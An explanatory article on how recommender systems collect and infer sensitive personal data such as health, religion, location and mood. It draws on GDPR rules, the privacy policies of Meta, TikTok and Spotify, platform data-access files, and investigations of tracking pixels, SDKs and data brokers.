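# Sensitive personal data in recommender systems: health, religion, location and inferred emotion

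## How recommender systems use personal data, and what makes some of it sensitive

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a user by predicting how the user will respond to them. Such systems recommend products on Amazon, videos on YouTube, job openings on LinkedIn, new friends on Facebook and possible partners on Match.com. They all need personal data. Jeckmans, Beye and colleagues write in *Privacy in Recommender Systems* that more detail about a user typically makes recommendations more accurate but also increases the threat to the user's privacy. Some of this detail concerns health, religion, location or mood, and often the user never entered any of it.

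### From a catalogue to a ranked list

Large services usually choose recommendations in stages. Google's introduction for developers, *推荐系统概览* ("Overview of recommendation systems"), uses YouTube as an example. Candidate generation first cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. A second model then predicts a response to each candidate and ranks them by score; it can be more precise because it has far fewer videos to process. A last step adjusts the order, for instance by dropping videos the user has explicitly disliked and lifting newer ones. The service records which of the recommended videos the user watches or skips, and uses that record as training data for the next round. Because users can only respond to what they see, each ranking affects the data used to train later ones.

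Users sometimes state their response with a star rating or a thumbs-up. Far more often, the system relies on implicit feedback, which is behaviour it treats as a sign of preference, such as a purchase, a product view or a film abandoned halfway. Implicit feedback requires no effort from the user, so there is much more of it, but it is crude. For *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a recommender on part of a dataset of about nine million Amazon fashion ratings and counted every rating as a positive signal, regardless of the score. Under this approach, even a one-star review of a maternity dress counts as interest in maternity dresses. They call this standard practice, because knowing that someone bought and rated an item is usually more informative than knowing the score.

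Advertising systems go through the same steps, with advertisements in place of candidate videos and predicted clicks or purchases in place of predicted viewing. An advertiser sets an audience, say women aged 25 to 40 in Warsaw, and the platform's algorithms select which of them see the advertisement. Panoptykon (2020), a Polish digital rights foundation, raised this with European regulators. Advertising and content recommendation often use the same profile. Koene, Perez and colleagues, in *Privacy concerns arising from internet service personalization filters*, name personalised content and targeted advertising as the two main uses of a user profile. "Recommender system" therefore includes advertisement ranking here. The main difference is that an outside party pays and sets the initial audience, so two organisations act on the user's data instead of one.

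### Collaborative filtering and embeddings

Some recommender systems compare descriptions of items, and recommend a third thriller to a user who liked two. Collaborative filtering needs no descriptions. It uses the behaviour of many users to recommend what people with similar histories chose. A service can therefore draw conclusions about someone who has disclosed very little, using data from people who behave similarly and may have disclosed more.

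There are a great many gaps. The Amazon fashion data cover about 1.1 million users and 199,000 products, and only 0.0042% of the possible user–product pairs ever occurred. To estimate the rest, the system gives every user and every item an embedding, a short list of numbers (Alfasi and colleagues used 20). The predicted response is the dot product of the two lists: multiply the first number of the user by the first number of the item, do the same with the second numbers, and so on, then add up the results. With two numbers each:

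score = (user₁ × item₁) + (user₂ × item₂)

Take an invented video service with four videos and two users, Ana (0.9, 0.1) and Ben (−0.6, 0.7).

| Video | Embedding | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel choir concert | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.83 | −0.40 |
| Meatless suppers | (0.8, −0.3) | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Football highlights | (0.0, 0.9) | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Horror trailer | (−0.7, 0.4) | −0.59 | 0.70 |

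Ana's score for the choir is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, the highest in her column, so the choir goes to the top of her page, while Ben gets the horror trailer.

In an introductory example, Google's *Collaborative filtering* assigns meanings to the numbers by hand. One represents how far a film is aimed at children or adults, and another how far it is a blockbuster or an arthouse film. It then adds that real systems learn the numbers automatically. Training starts with arbitrary values that have no assigned meaning and repeatedly adjusts them so that scores rise for pairs that occurred and fall for pairs that did not.

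Now suppose that many of the service's users are churchgoers who watch the choir, cook without meat during Lent and avoid horror films. With only two numbers to describe each user, the system can reproduce this pattern well by giving a high first number to those users, the choir and the suppers, and a low one to the horror trailer. The first number then tracks religious practice, even though the word "church" appears nowhere in the data.

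A new user, Dev, watches only the meatless suppers video. If Dev's embedding starts at (0, 0), training moves it in the direction of that video's embedding, say to (0.4, −0.15). Dev's scores are now 0.33 for the choir, −0.14 for football and −0.34 for horror, so the choir ranks first. The scores would be the same whether Dev is a devout Catholic or a vegetarian who has never been inside a church.

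Unlike in the example, a single number in a real embedding rarely matches one clear concept, because the information is spread across several numbers, as Alfasi and colleagues note. They recovered some of it by applying a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a larger set, to product embeddings that the system had learned from purchases alone. Some of the resulting features lined up with women's product categories. Turning those features up or down shifted the gender mix of the recommended products, while most of the list stayed the same. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) did something similar with films and music in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, and found features for genre, decade and popularity. In one of their film models, the 50 films that most strongly activated the "horror" feature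 were all horror films.

Those two experiments mostly concern what embeddings reveal about items. Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, tested what embeddings reveal about users. They trained a recommender only on viewing or listening histories, froze it, and then trained a second network to guess each user's gender from the embedding. The second network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rates for men and for women, so guessing gives 50%) of about 70% for 6,040 film viewers and 67% for 8,663 music listeners. These results are well above chance but far from certain for any one person. None of the three teams tested religion, so the churchgoing number remains an illustration of the mechanism. Experiments on religion, health and sexual orientation are needed to show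 how well models recover those traits in practice.

### Provided, observed and inferred data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, sorts personal data by origin. The consultation draft of its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020) distinguishes between data that a user actively discloses (provided data), data that arise from the use of a service or device (observed data), and data that a company creates from the other two (inferred data). The food and church examples below follow the EDPB's, and the others are illustrations.

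| | Provided | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | A user enters a diabetes diagnosis in a fitness app | A loyalty card records the user's food shopping | A company estimates the user's state of health from the shopping and the energy content of the foods |
| Religion | A user names a congregation in a profile | A phone reports its position at a church every Sunday | A platform files the user under "interested in Christianity" |
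| Location | A user types in a home town | A phone sends its coordinates throughout the day | A service concludes that the phone spends its nights at the user's home |
| Emotion | A user picks "sad" from a menu of moods | A platform stores the words of the user's posts | A platform concludes from certain words that the user is feeling low |

Users have less control over the types of data further right in the table. A person can leave a profile field blank and, with effort, switch off some tracking. An inference is harder to contest because the person may not know it exists. Observed and inferred data are also less distinct than the table suggests, because a recommender that counts a viewing as a sign of interest has already made an inference, even before anyone uses it to infer health or religion.

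### Why some data count as sensitive

The reference definition is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 9 prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception, such as explicit consent, applies. The categories are:

- health
- sex life or sexual orientation
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- political opinions
- racial or ethnic origin
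- trade union membership
- genetic data
- biometric data, where the purpose is to identify a person uniquely

For beliefs, opinions, origin and union membership, the wording covers any data "revealing" them, and courts have had to decide how broadly to interpret that word.

Other people can use any of these categories of data to harm the person they describe. An employer, landlord or lender can discriminate. The EDPB warns that advertisers who target by such traits, directly or indirectly, may hide job, housing and credit offers from whole groups. Exposure of a person's faith or sexual orientation can lead to violence in some families and some countries, and a stalker or an abusive partner can use a location record to find someone. Companies can use emotion to coerce people less visibly, by timing messages for when a person feels low and is least able to resist. The EDPB describes this as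 influencing thought and behaviour surreptitiously. Both warnings remain in the final text of its guidelines from April 2021, published in Danish as *Retningslinjer 8/2020 vedrørende målretning mod brugere af sociale medier* (2021).

Personal data can also be sensitive because its exposure causes shame. *Privacy Aspects of Recommender Systems* (Friedman, Knijnenburg and colleagues, 2015) recalls the well-known story of a father who learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy after the US retailer Target sent her coupons for baby clothes and cribs. The paper also points out that even a wrong inference can do harm, since an insurer who prices by risk or an employer who is prejudiced may act on it without proof. The damage can be permanent, because people cannot replace their genes or ethnic origin as they can a leaked password, and many cannot shed a diagnosis.

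The Article 9 list does not include location, emotion, age, gender or income, so the gender inference in Escobedo and colleagues' experiment, taken alone, falls outside it. "Sensitive data" is a wider term for personal data that laws or people treat as needing extra protection. Data outside the list can reveal data inside it, which makes the omissions less important. Repeated visits to a dialysis clinic, for example, are location data that reveal a good deal about a person's health. A long record of low mood may also reveal health data, since the GDPR's definition includes mental health.

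### Kind of data, or context of use?

A list like Article 9 treats certain kinds of data, such as a diagnosis, as sensitive wherever they appear. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different account, called contextual integrity. In her view, each social setting has norms about how information should flow, and a flow that departs from them breaches privacy. Judging a flow requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is and on what terms it passes. A patient can tell a doctor about an infection without any breach, but if the clinic's website passes the same fact to an advertising company, the recipient and the terms violate the norms. Jeckmans and colleagues take a related approach to recommenders, treating privacy as keeping information within its intended scope, which covers its audience, permitted uses and lifetime.

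European law contains elements of both views. Recital 51 of the GDPR, part of its explanatory preamble, refers in one sentence to data that are sensitive "by their nature" and to risks from "the context of their processing". The EDPB tries to apply both views in its draft. One recorded visit to a place of worship is generally not special category data, but it may become so if a company combines it with other data or because of the purpose it is used for. For example, if a church uses a man's status updates about attending services to target him with religious messages, the updates are special category data. This holds even if the resulting label is wrong or is softened to "interested in".

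Recommenders expose a weakness in each view. A list is easy to state and check, but any item can become a proxy for a listed trait, as the meatless suppers did. A broad reading of the list covers most of a viewing history, while a narrow one misses the inferences. Context handles proxies better, but it requires settled norms, and nobody can say with much confidence what those are for a ten-year-old video feed. Any norms that do exist may also be bad.

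Dev's embedding is the hard case for both. No one at the service labelled Dev "Christian". Koene and colleagues ask whether knowledge that is only implicit in a profile avoids invading privacy if nobody has looked it up. The EDPB's draft leans towards yes. Under the draft, holding large amounts of data that could reveal special categories does not by itself trigger Article 9, provided the company draws no such inference and takes measures to prevent one. But a recommender that puts the choir at the top of Dev's page is already acting on the pattern without needing a label, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether the company has met the condition.

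### Where the evidence comes from

Companies disclose some of what they collect in their privacy policies and in the data files that users can request, but these cover only what a company chooses or has to disclose. Researchers who run traffic tests can record what an app or website sends and to whom, but cannot see what happens to the data after they arrive. In prediction experiments, researchers recruit people whose traits they know and measure how well a model infers those traits from behaviour. A good score shows that a company could infer those traits, but not whether any company does. In attack experiments, researchers act as outsiders and try to extract private facts from a recommender's outputs or embeddings.

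Auditors of live platforms run scripted accounts or buy advertisements and record who sees what, without access to the underlying model. Surveys and choice experiments measure what users know and what they would give up for privacy, though users may behave differently in everyday use. Engineers test a protection by repeating an attack with the protection in place and measuring how much it reduces recommendation accuracy. Court and regulatory records sometimes contain internal documents that outside researchers could not get, but only for companies that have been investigated or sued.

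## What companies say they collect: privacy policies and users' own data files

Privacy policies and the data files that users can request are useful evidence because a company cannot easily disown them. For example, Spotify states in its policy that it infers listeners' ages, so researchers don't need an experiment to show this.

But lawyers draft policies broadly, partly to cover products that do not exist yet. A policy can show that a company has reserved the right to use some kind of data, and often that the company already collects it. Readers can rarely tell from a policy whether the data affect what users see.

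### What three policies cover

Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) has been in force since December 2025 and covers Facebook and Instagram. Spotify's *Privacy Policy* (2026) took effect for US residents in July 2026. TikTok's *Privacy Policy* (2025) is the US version from March 2025, and the table marks TikTok's 2026 additions.

| | Meta | TikTok (US) | Spotify (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, beliefs, sexual orientation | Whatever users choose to provide | Whatever users disclose in posts and surveys | No separate entry |
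| Location | GPS, if device settings allow it; other location-related data | Approximate, from SIM card and IP address; GPS with permission (added 2026) | City or region from IP address; precise location with permission |
| Device and sensors | Device identifiers, whether the app is in the foreground, whether the mouse is moving | Device identifiers, keystroke rhythms, battery state, names of apps and files | Device identifiers, how the user moves or holds the device, speakers on the same wifi |
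| Contacts and messages | Friends and followers, messages | Phone contacts with permission, messages | Messages, interactions with other users |
| AI features | Conversations with Meta AI | Messages to shopping assistants; other AI interactions (added 2026) | Prompts |
| Inferences it names | Interests, preferences | Age, gender, interests | Age, interests, preferences |

Meta is unusually direct about the first row. It lists religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and union membership as information with "special protections". If users choose to provide such information, Meta uses it to personalise its products, but not to show them ads. Meta may therefore use the faith a user names in a profile to rank posts.

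Spotify's policy has no entry for health or religion, but the company keeps streaming histories and search queries, and those will include a daily prayer podcast or a series about living with bipolar disorder. Readers can therefore infer little from a category's absence in a policy about whether the data contain it. Meta's clause has a similar gap, because it covers what people choose to provide. Meta also records which types of content people view and for how long, and lists that record among the data for both feeds and ads. The clause does not specify whether watching twenty videos about chemotherapy counts as providing health information.

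Spotify explains most plainly how location affects recommendations. It says that, with the user's permission, it uses precise location to suggest concerts and show what is popular nearby. It also says that one person's streaming at a location could influence what it suggests to other people nearby. That passage makes no exception for hospitals or churches.

TikTok's 2025 policy describes the most extensive analysis of images and sound. TikTok may detect faces, bodies and their attributes in users' videos, along with the words people speak, for purposes that include "demographic classification" and recommending content and ads. It may also collect faceprints and voiceprints, asking permission where the law requires it. Meta records the position and orientation of its virtual-reality headsets and controllers. Neither TikTok nor Spotify lists mood among the things it infers about users, and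 a patent on detecting emotion would show only that a company thought the idea worth protecting.

Some data come from outside the service. Advertisers tell TikTok what people bought on other websites and in physical shops. Meta receives similar reports, even about people who are logged out or have no account. Spotify's advertising partners send it their own inferences about a listener's interests, so Spotify's profile of a listener can include another company's guesses without the listener doing anything on Spotify.

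Readers of a privacy policy often can't tell which data the company uses for which purpose. Spotify's policy has a table matching purposes to data, but the first purpose, providing the service, covers recommendations together with setting up accounts and sharing links. The data listed for it include street addresses, voice recordings, private messages and payment details, so a reader can't tell whether private messages affect recommendations. Duke University (2025) also criticised Spotify for describing its sources of data in non-exhaustive language, which lets it collect more than consumers might expect. Meta's policy is somewhat better because it has a separate list for personalisation, but that list covers feeds, ads and friend suggestions together, and Meta says only that the data it uses "could include" the items on it.

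### The TikTok dispute of January 2026

On January 22, 2026, a new joint venture with majority-American ownership took over TikTok's US business, which the Chinese company ByteDance had controlled. Users who opened the app met a pop-up about new terms and could continue only by agreeing to them. Some of them read the new privacy policy, and found that the information they provide might include their:

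- race or ethnicity, and national origin
- religious beliefs
- mental or physical health diagnoses
- sex life or sexual orientation
- status as transgender or nonbinary
- citizenship or immigration status
- finances

Immigration status caused the most alarm. Federal immigration enforcement had recently expanded in Minnesota, where border agents shot and killed a protester that week. Some users suggested that TikTok was building a database of immigrants, according to Malwarebytes' *TikTok's privacy update mentions immigration status. Here's why* (2026), and others promised to delete their accounts. Some of the press also took the list to be new, as in The A.V. Club's headline *TikTok now specifically tracks immigration status and gender identity*.

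The immigration wording had already appeared in several earlier versions of the policy, including the one from August 2024, according to Paromita Pain, a professor of global media interviewed for *TikTok users panic over the app's 'immigration data' collection* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The likely reason is a California law, AB-947, which added citizenship and immigration status to the state's definition of sensitive personal information. Malwarebytes explains that companies have to disclose how they process such information even if they never seek it out.

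TikTok gave the same explanation in a statement that Social Media Today published. The company said that it processes what people voluntarily post and that the law requires it to tell them so. If a woman talks about her visa in a video, TikTok holds information about her immigration status just by storing the video.

This answer holds for the list, but other parts of the policy did change. iwirednews' *TikTok just changed its Terms of Service* (2026), a repost of a Mashable article, compares the old and new wording. In December 2025, TikTok wrote that it processed the sensitive categories only to provide the platform and within other legal exemptions. In January it wrote that it processed them "in accordance with applicable law", for example for purposes that California permits. The new wording is looser, though the practical difference may be small, since TikTok could already argue that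 recommending videos is part of providing the platform. The new policy also allows TikTok to use people's data for ads outside the app, while the old one mentioned only ads inside it.

Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, found further additions to TikTok's US terms. *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations* (Duong and Naidu, 2026) lists interactions with AI features, how long and how often people use the app, what they do on websites they open in its built-in browser, and details of how their purchases are delivered. Most of these are ordinary behavioural data of the kind recommenders use, and they attracted far less attention than the immigration clause.

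Location was the biggest change. TikTok's 2025 policy had stated that current versions of the app collected no GPS data from US users. Under the new policy, it may collect precise location, depending on the user's settings. Rohrbaugh's *What You Risk When You Click "Agree"* points out that an IP address generally places someone in a city, while GPS is accurate to within several metres. Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of the privacy group EPIC, told *CBS News* (2026) that this was the starkest change because the old policy had explicitly ruled out precise GPS data. Fitzgerald added that people should be concerned, since precise location can reveal an address or even which floor of an apartment building someone is on. TikTok's European policy had included precise location since October 2025.

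Early reports disagreed about whether Americans would have to opt in or opt out. The Mashable article said TikTok collected precise location unless the user had opted out. TikTok answered the question on February 11, when it announced the Local Feed, the feature that needed the data. According to *Introducing the Local Feed* (2026), precise location is off by default, available only to adults and active only while the app is in use. The feed is a tab of nearby posts, which TikTok selects by location, topic and time of posting. The company has therefore said outright that location affects what users see, which is more than most privacy policies disclose.

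So the people who feared for their immigration status were mostly focused on the wrong clause, though they still had some reason to worry. Rohrbaugh notes that until April 2025 TikTok's policy was to notify users before giving their data to law enforcement, and that it now promises to do so only where the law requires it. Malwarebytes, citing Forbes, adds that TikTok has declined to say whether it shares data with the US immigration enforcement agency.

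TikTok has since rewritten the disputed passage. The monitoring service ConductAtlas recorded a version from a policy dated May 2026 in *Sensitive Personal Information Disclosure and Processing*. It attributes the categories to state law and says users may choose whether to include such information in their posts. That may reassure users, but it concerns only the data they provide. A recommender could also use the languages, songs and legal-advice videos in someone's viewing to infer that they are an immigrant, even if their posts never mention it.

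The length of a company's list is also a poor guide to how much it collects. Meta's *United States Regional Privacy Notice* (2025) lists California's sensitive categories in detail, including measurements of nervous-system activity, but omits immigration status, even though Facebook users presumably discuss their visas on the platform.

### Conversations with AI assistants

People tell chatbots things they would not put in a profile. Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used text and voice conversations with its AI features to help decide which posts, reels, groups and ads people see. Meta (2025) announced the change in October 2025, when more than a billion people used its assistant, Meta AI, every month. In Meta's example, a user who chats about hiking then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

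Users cannot opt out of having their conversations with Meta AI used for personalisation. According to MacRumors (2025), the only way to avoid it is not to talk to the assistant, although Meta does offer general controls over ads and feeds. Meta excluded conversations from before December 16 and did not launch this use of conversations in the EU or the UK. WhatsApp conversations with Meta AI affect Facebook and Instagram only if the user has linked the accounts.

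Meta's policy lists messages exchanged with its AI among the data it uses for personalisation, but that list does not mention messages between people. By that list, Meta can use what someone tells its AI about a divorce to rank content, but not what they tell a friend on Messenger. The policy also lists AI conversations among the data used for ads that Meta shows inside other companies' apps.

Meta says it does not use conversations about religious or political views, sexual orientation, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership to show people ads. This list is close to the one in Article 9 of the GDPR and has many of the same omissions. It omits location, income, immigration status and relationship trouble, as well as mood, unless Meta counts mood as health.

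The exclusion is also limited to ads, and Meta's promise does not mention feeds. Under its privacy policy, Meta may use specially protected information that users choose to provide to personalise everything except ads. Together, the two documents suggest that a conversation about depression could change which groups or videos Meta recommends, although the company has not spelled out that case. If the recommendations did change, the conversation could also affect ads indirectly, because a user who lingers on the recommended videos creates new viewing data, which Meta lists among the data it uses for ads. Meta may prevent this internally, but its documents do not show that it does.

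Meta also has to recognise a religious conversation before it can set it aside. "I'm losing my faith" is easy to catch. But Meta would probably classify as cooking a request for meatless dinners for six Fridays starting in late February, even though it suggests that the user observes Lent. That request reveals about as much as the viewing habits of Dev, the invented user whose one cooking video led the recommender to a gospel choir.

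Spotify has taken a similar step with less publicity. It classes prompts to its AI features as usage data, along with streaming history, and uses this data to personalise recommendations and train its models. A listener who asks for a playlist "for my first Ramadan" gives Spotify information about their religion that it would otherwise have to infer.

### What users get when they ask for their data

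Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data. The company must also tell them why the data is processed, who receives it and how long it is kept. In principle, the response reveals much more than a privacy policy because it concerns a specific person. In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how well Instagram, TikTok and YouTube comply.

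The researchers began by comparing what the three platforms put in their files as of December 2024. They then ran sock-puppet accounts, which are artificial accounts with scripted behaviour, to check whether the files were accurate. Each account watched 20 to 25 short videos per session, for 15 to 60 seconds each, and liked some of them at random. After nearly thirty sessions on each platform, the researchers requested the accounts' files and compared them with their own logs. They also collected files from real users, ten in each of eight countries, and surveyed 400 people in Germany, France, Italy and Spain about how understandable the files were.

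| In the user's file? | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch history | Up to two weeks | About six months, longer for some users | Since the user joined |
| Inferred interests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activity on other sites and apps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advertisers that targeted the user, and how they got the data | Yes | No | No |
| Why a particular ad appeared | No | No (some detail in the app) | No |
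| Purposes, recipients and storage periods | No | No | No |

TikTok's file matched the researchers' log completely, and YouTube's contained 99.5% of the logged activity. Instagram's file omitted every video that the test account had watched in Reels, the app's short-video feed, although it did record the account's likes there. Watch time is an obvious signal of interest in a short-video feed, so the missing data is the kind that matters most for recommendations. These results come from one test account per platform and may differ for other accounts.

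The files also varied for no apparent reason. Some TikTok users received about 180 days of viewing history and others about 455, even within Germany and within France. When the researchers requested YouTube's file again, 12% of the earlier entries had disappeared, most of them ads. None of the platforms included a guide to what the entries meant.

The files disclose only part of what a platform has inferred about a user, and these inferences are the main concern with sensitive data. Instagram and TikTok list inferred interests or topics, which shows users some of the labels in their profiles. YouTube's file has no such list, and the researchers don't report finding one elsewhere. The file also lacks likes and login records, but the researchers found those in the wider Google file.

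Even the two lists are far from complete. A list of topics is much easier to read than an embedding, but the recommender may use the embedding to order videos. Dev's file could truthfully contain "cooking" and nothing about religion while the recommender still ranked the choir first. The files also omit the reasons for showing a particular ad, so users can't check a suspicion that they saw an ad for antidepressants because they had watched sad videos for a week. Karnam and colleagues think this omission may conflict with the spirit of the GDPR's requirement to give meaningful information about automated decisions, including profiling.

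The researchers could verify the viewing history because they had watched the videos themselves and kept a log, but they had no equivalent record of what YouTube had inferred about their account. More test accounts would not solve this problem, because a file with no inferences looks the same whether the platform made none or withheld them.

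## Where the data has gone: traffic tests and documented cases of exposure

When a website passes data to another company, the visitor's browser often sends it, so outsiders can record the transfer. These recordings reveal some of what privacy policies leave out. Location data are harder to trace because they pass through companies that rarely name their sources or customers, so the evidence comes more from journalism and court cases.

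### How data travel between companies

A tracking pixel is code that an advertising platform supplies and website owners add to their pages, usually to find out whether their ads bring in customers. Early pixels were invisible images one pixel wide, hence the name. Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq (2026), in *PixelConfig*, took apart Meta's pixel, which runs on about a quarter of the web. Suppose a patient opens a clinic's booking page that contains it:

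1. The page loads Meta's code, along with settings specific to that clinic.
2. The code reports the visit to Meta, including the addresses of this page and the previous one. If the patient clicks a button, the code usually reports the text on the button too.
3. Each report carries identifiers, such as the IP address, details of the device and cookies (small files that the browser stores). If the patient is logged in to Facebook and the browser allows it, one cookie contains their Facebook user number.
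4. If the clinic has switched on a feature called Automatic Advanced Matching, the code also copies details that the patient types into a form, such as a name or email address, and sends them in scrambled form.
5. Meta matches the report to a Facebook account and can use it to choose ads.

The scrambling in step 4 does not hide the patient from Meta, because Meta scrambles its own users' details the same way and looks for matches. The page address and button text can also be revealing. On Healthgrades, a US directory of doctors, the pixel's settings covered clicks on buttons labelled "hiv", "autism" and "schizophrenia".

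Apps send data through software development kits (SDKs), which are packages of code from other companies. A kit can use the permissions the user gave the app, so a user who shares their location with a weather app may also be sharing it with an advertising kit. In *Your Signal, Their Data*, Girish, Reardon and colleagues (2025) studied 52 kits that scan for nearby wifi routers and Bluetooth devices, and found them in 9,976 Android apps. Routers rarely move, and public databases record where many of them are, so a list of nearby routers can locate a phone without GPS. When the researchers ran apps containing these kits on a modified phone, 86% of them collected identifiers, email addresses, coordinates or scan results.

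To combine records from different apps, companies need a common label, such as the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in every app. It contains no name, and users can reset it. But 19% of the kits in Girish and colleagues' study linked resettable identifiers to permanent ones, such as a hardware address, so a company can still recognise the phone after a reset.

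Real-time bidding spreads the data much further. When an app has space for an ad, it sends a request to an exchange, which forwards it to dozens or hundreds of possible bidders. *Your Phone Sends Your Location 747 Times a Day* (Jackson, 2026) explains that the request can include the phone's coordinates, its identifier and the name of the app. If the app displays prayer times, its name alone suggests the user's religion. Only one bidder shows an ad, but all of them receive the request.

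Data brokers gather records from sources like these, link those that share an identifier or address, and sell the result. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, has collected more than 100 files that people requested from brokers. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) examined files from one large broker, Acxiom. They contained predictions in more than 3,000 categories, including alcohol use, body mass index and the chance of getting a mammogram. The files also listed more than 100 buyers, among them insurers, banks and the drug company Janssen. Tracey Reed, a nonprofit worker in Oregon, received 58 pages and said much of the information was wrong.

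Pixels are the most direct of these routes to a recommender, because they send data straight to companies such as Meta and TikTok that rank ads and posts. Kits, auctions and brokers mostly supply advertisers, who use the data to define the audience from which a platform then selects who sees an ad.

### How investigators record the traffic

In *Analyzing Third-Party Data Leaks on EU Healthcare Websites*, Rajapaksha, Heino and colleagues describe the standard procedure. To test a site by hand, they cleared the browser's cookies, refused all tracking on the site's banner and entered a search. They used Chrome's developer tools to log every request the browser made, then checked the log for page addresses and search terms sent to outside companies. Automating most of this work let them test 480 hospital and clinic websites, 20 in each of 24 EU countries.

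Of these websites, 60.2% sent the address of the page to an outside company without consent. Among the 399 sites with a search function, 58.9% sent out the search term. Google received page addresses from almost half of all the sites. Some recipients were services that market themselves as privacy-friendly, so not every leak went to an advertising system.

Apps take more work to test. Investigators route a phone's traffic through a computer they control, or modify the phone to record what each app reads and sends. Neither method captures data that a company's server later passes on.

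### Doctors' appointments on Doctoralia

Doctoralia is a website where patients in Latin America and Europe find doctors and book appointments. Its parent company handles 25 million bookings a month across 13 countries, according to Docplanner's *Helping people live longer, healthier lives*. For The Markup's *How TikTok and Google ended up with information about doctors' appointments* (2026), reporters from that US newsroom and from Agência Pública, a Brazilian one, logged the traffic from Doctoralia's sites in several countries as visitors searched and booked. They found that:

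- in São Paulo, a search for a gynaecologist sent the specialty to Google, and a booking sent the doctor's name and the date and time
- in Cartagena, Colombia, booking a dermatologist sent the doctor's name and the date and time to LinkedIn
- in Bogotá and in Mexico, bookings sent information about the appointment to TikTok.

The data the reporters reviewed contained no patient names. But the trackers often attached unique IDs, even before a visitor typed a name or email address, and the platforms say they can use such IDs to link browsing to a person's profile.

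Melo and Lecher (2026), in *Doctoralia compartilha dados de saúde com Google, TikTok e LinkedIn*, measured the transfer of data, but any conclusion about illness is an inference. A gynaecologist told them that a search in that specialty could reflect a pregnancy, infertility, a choice of contraception or worry after risky sex. Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine said that a patient's search for a specialist involves no sensitive data. The country's health insurance regulator disagreed and said that booking information may reveal aspects of a person's health. The regulator has the better argument, because few people book a radiation oncologist without a serious reason, even if a dermatology booking reveals little.

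Docplanner said in September that it used the trackers to measure its own social media campaigns, that the platforms did not pay for the information and that it does not sell personal data, according to Novaknown's *Your Doctoralia Appointment Details May Have Gone to TikTok* (2026). That may well be true, but it is about Docplanner's motives, not what the recipients could do with the data. In October the company said that an internal review had found no privacy concerns. The Markup's *World's largest health appointment platform dumps its web trackers after Markup investigation* (2026) reports that by then Docplanner had removed the trackers or changed them so that they no longer collected personal information. The platforms say that sending them health data breaks their terms of use.

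Neither article documents harm to a patient, though the data went directly to companies that run recommenders. The Markup notes that such companies can use tracker data to target ads, but nobody tested whether booking a psychologist changed a patient's ads or TikTok feed. An earlier audit by Zeng and colleagues, which Ghani and colleagues cite, suggests a real but modest effect on ads. A profile received 2.3 more health ads for every 100 health pages it visited.

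Other health services have shared more intimate details. The Markup's *Out of control* (2022), a joint investigation with the health news site STAT, examined 50 telehealth companies. On 13 of their websites, at least one tracker collected patients' answers to medical questions. WorkIt, which treats addiction, sent answers about drug use and self-harm to Facebook.

Meta has since introduced a restricted mode for its pixel, called Core Setup, which is supposed to cut page addresses down to the site's name and block custom details. In 2024 it was active on 34.3% of the health websites whose pixel settings Ghani and colleagues could recover from an internet archive. It sometimes failed even where it was active. The pixel on Ohio State University's medical site sent Meta a scrambled copy of the full page address, and Meta could probably work out the original by scrambling the addresses of the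 site's public pages and looking for a match.

### How location becomes health or religious data

Many buildings have a single purpose, so a record of where a phone has been can reveal a trait without much analysis. Take an invented week from one phone:

| When | Where | Likely conclusion | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | A house on Mill Lane | The phone's owner lives there | A live-in carer |
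| Monday, Wednesday and Friday, 7 to 11 a.m. | A dialysis clinic | Kidney failure | Driving a relative to treatment |
| Tuesday, 7 to 8 p.m. | A church basement | Christian | An Alcoholics Anonymous meeting |
| Saturday, 10 a.m. to noon | A synagogue | Jewish | A friend's bar mitzvah |

The record contains no name, but a buyer can find one from the first row by looking up who lives in the house on Mill Lane. Linking a nameless record to a person this way is called re-identification.

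The other rows reveal more when combined. Four hours three times a week is a common dialysis schedule, and a nurse at the clinic would probably stay longer. If the Saturday visits continue for months, the Tuesdays at the church are less likely to be for worship and more likely to be for a support group, which makes them evidence about the person's health.

*Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too* (Scaturro and Zenda, KFF Health News, October 2026) describes patients who believe that advertisers already use location like this. Chris McQueen, who was treated for leukaemia in San Diego, saw ads for juice cleanses, "natural" cancer cures and Mexican clinics during visits to an oncologist. McQueen and others suspect that brokers tracked their phones, inferred their illnesses and sold that information to companies with unproven treatments.

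McQueen saw the ads, but the explanation for them is a guess. A web search about leukaemia or a pixel on a hospital's website could have led to the same ads, and a patient in an oncologist's waiting room may be more likely to notice them. A traffic test could not have settled the question because it does not show how a bidder chose its ad. McQueen describes feeling sick at the tracking and fears that other patients will try a fake cure instead of following their doctors' advice, though that harm is so far undocumented.

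The evidence that brokers have held the necessary data is firmer. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the broker Kochava sold location data from hundreds of millions of phones, and that buyers could use it to trace visits to hospitals, churches and abortion clinics. Kochava settled in May 2026, according to the KFF story republished by The Gilmer Mirror, a Texas newspaper. HIPAA, the US law on patient privacy, does not cover location data from a patient's phone, even inside a hospital.

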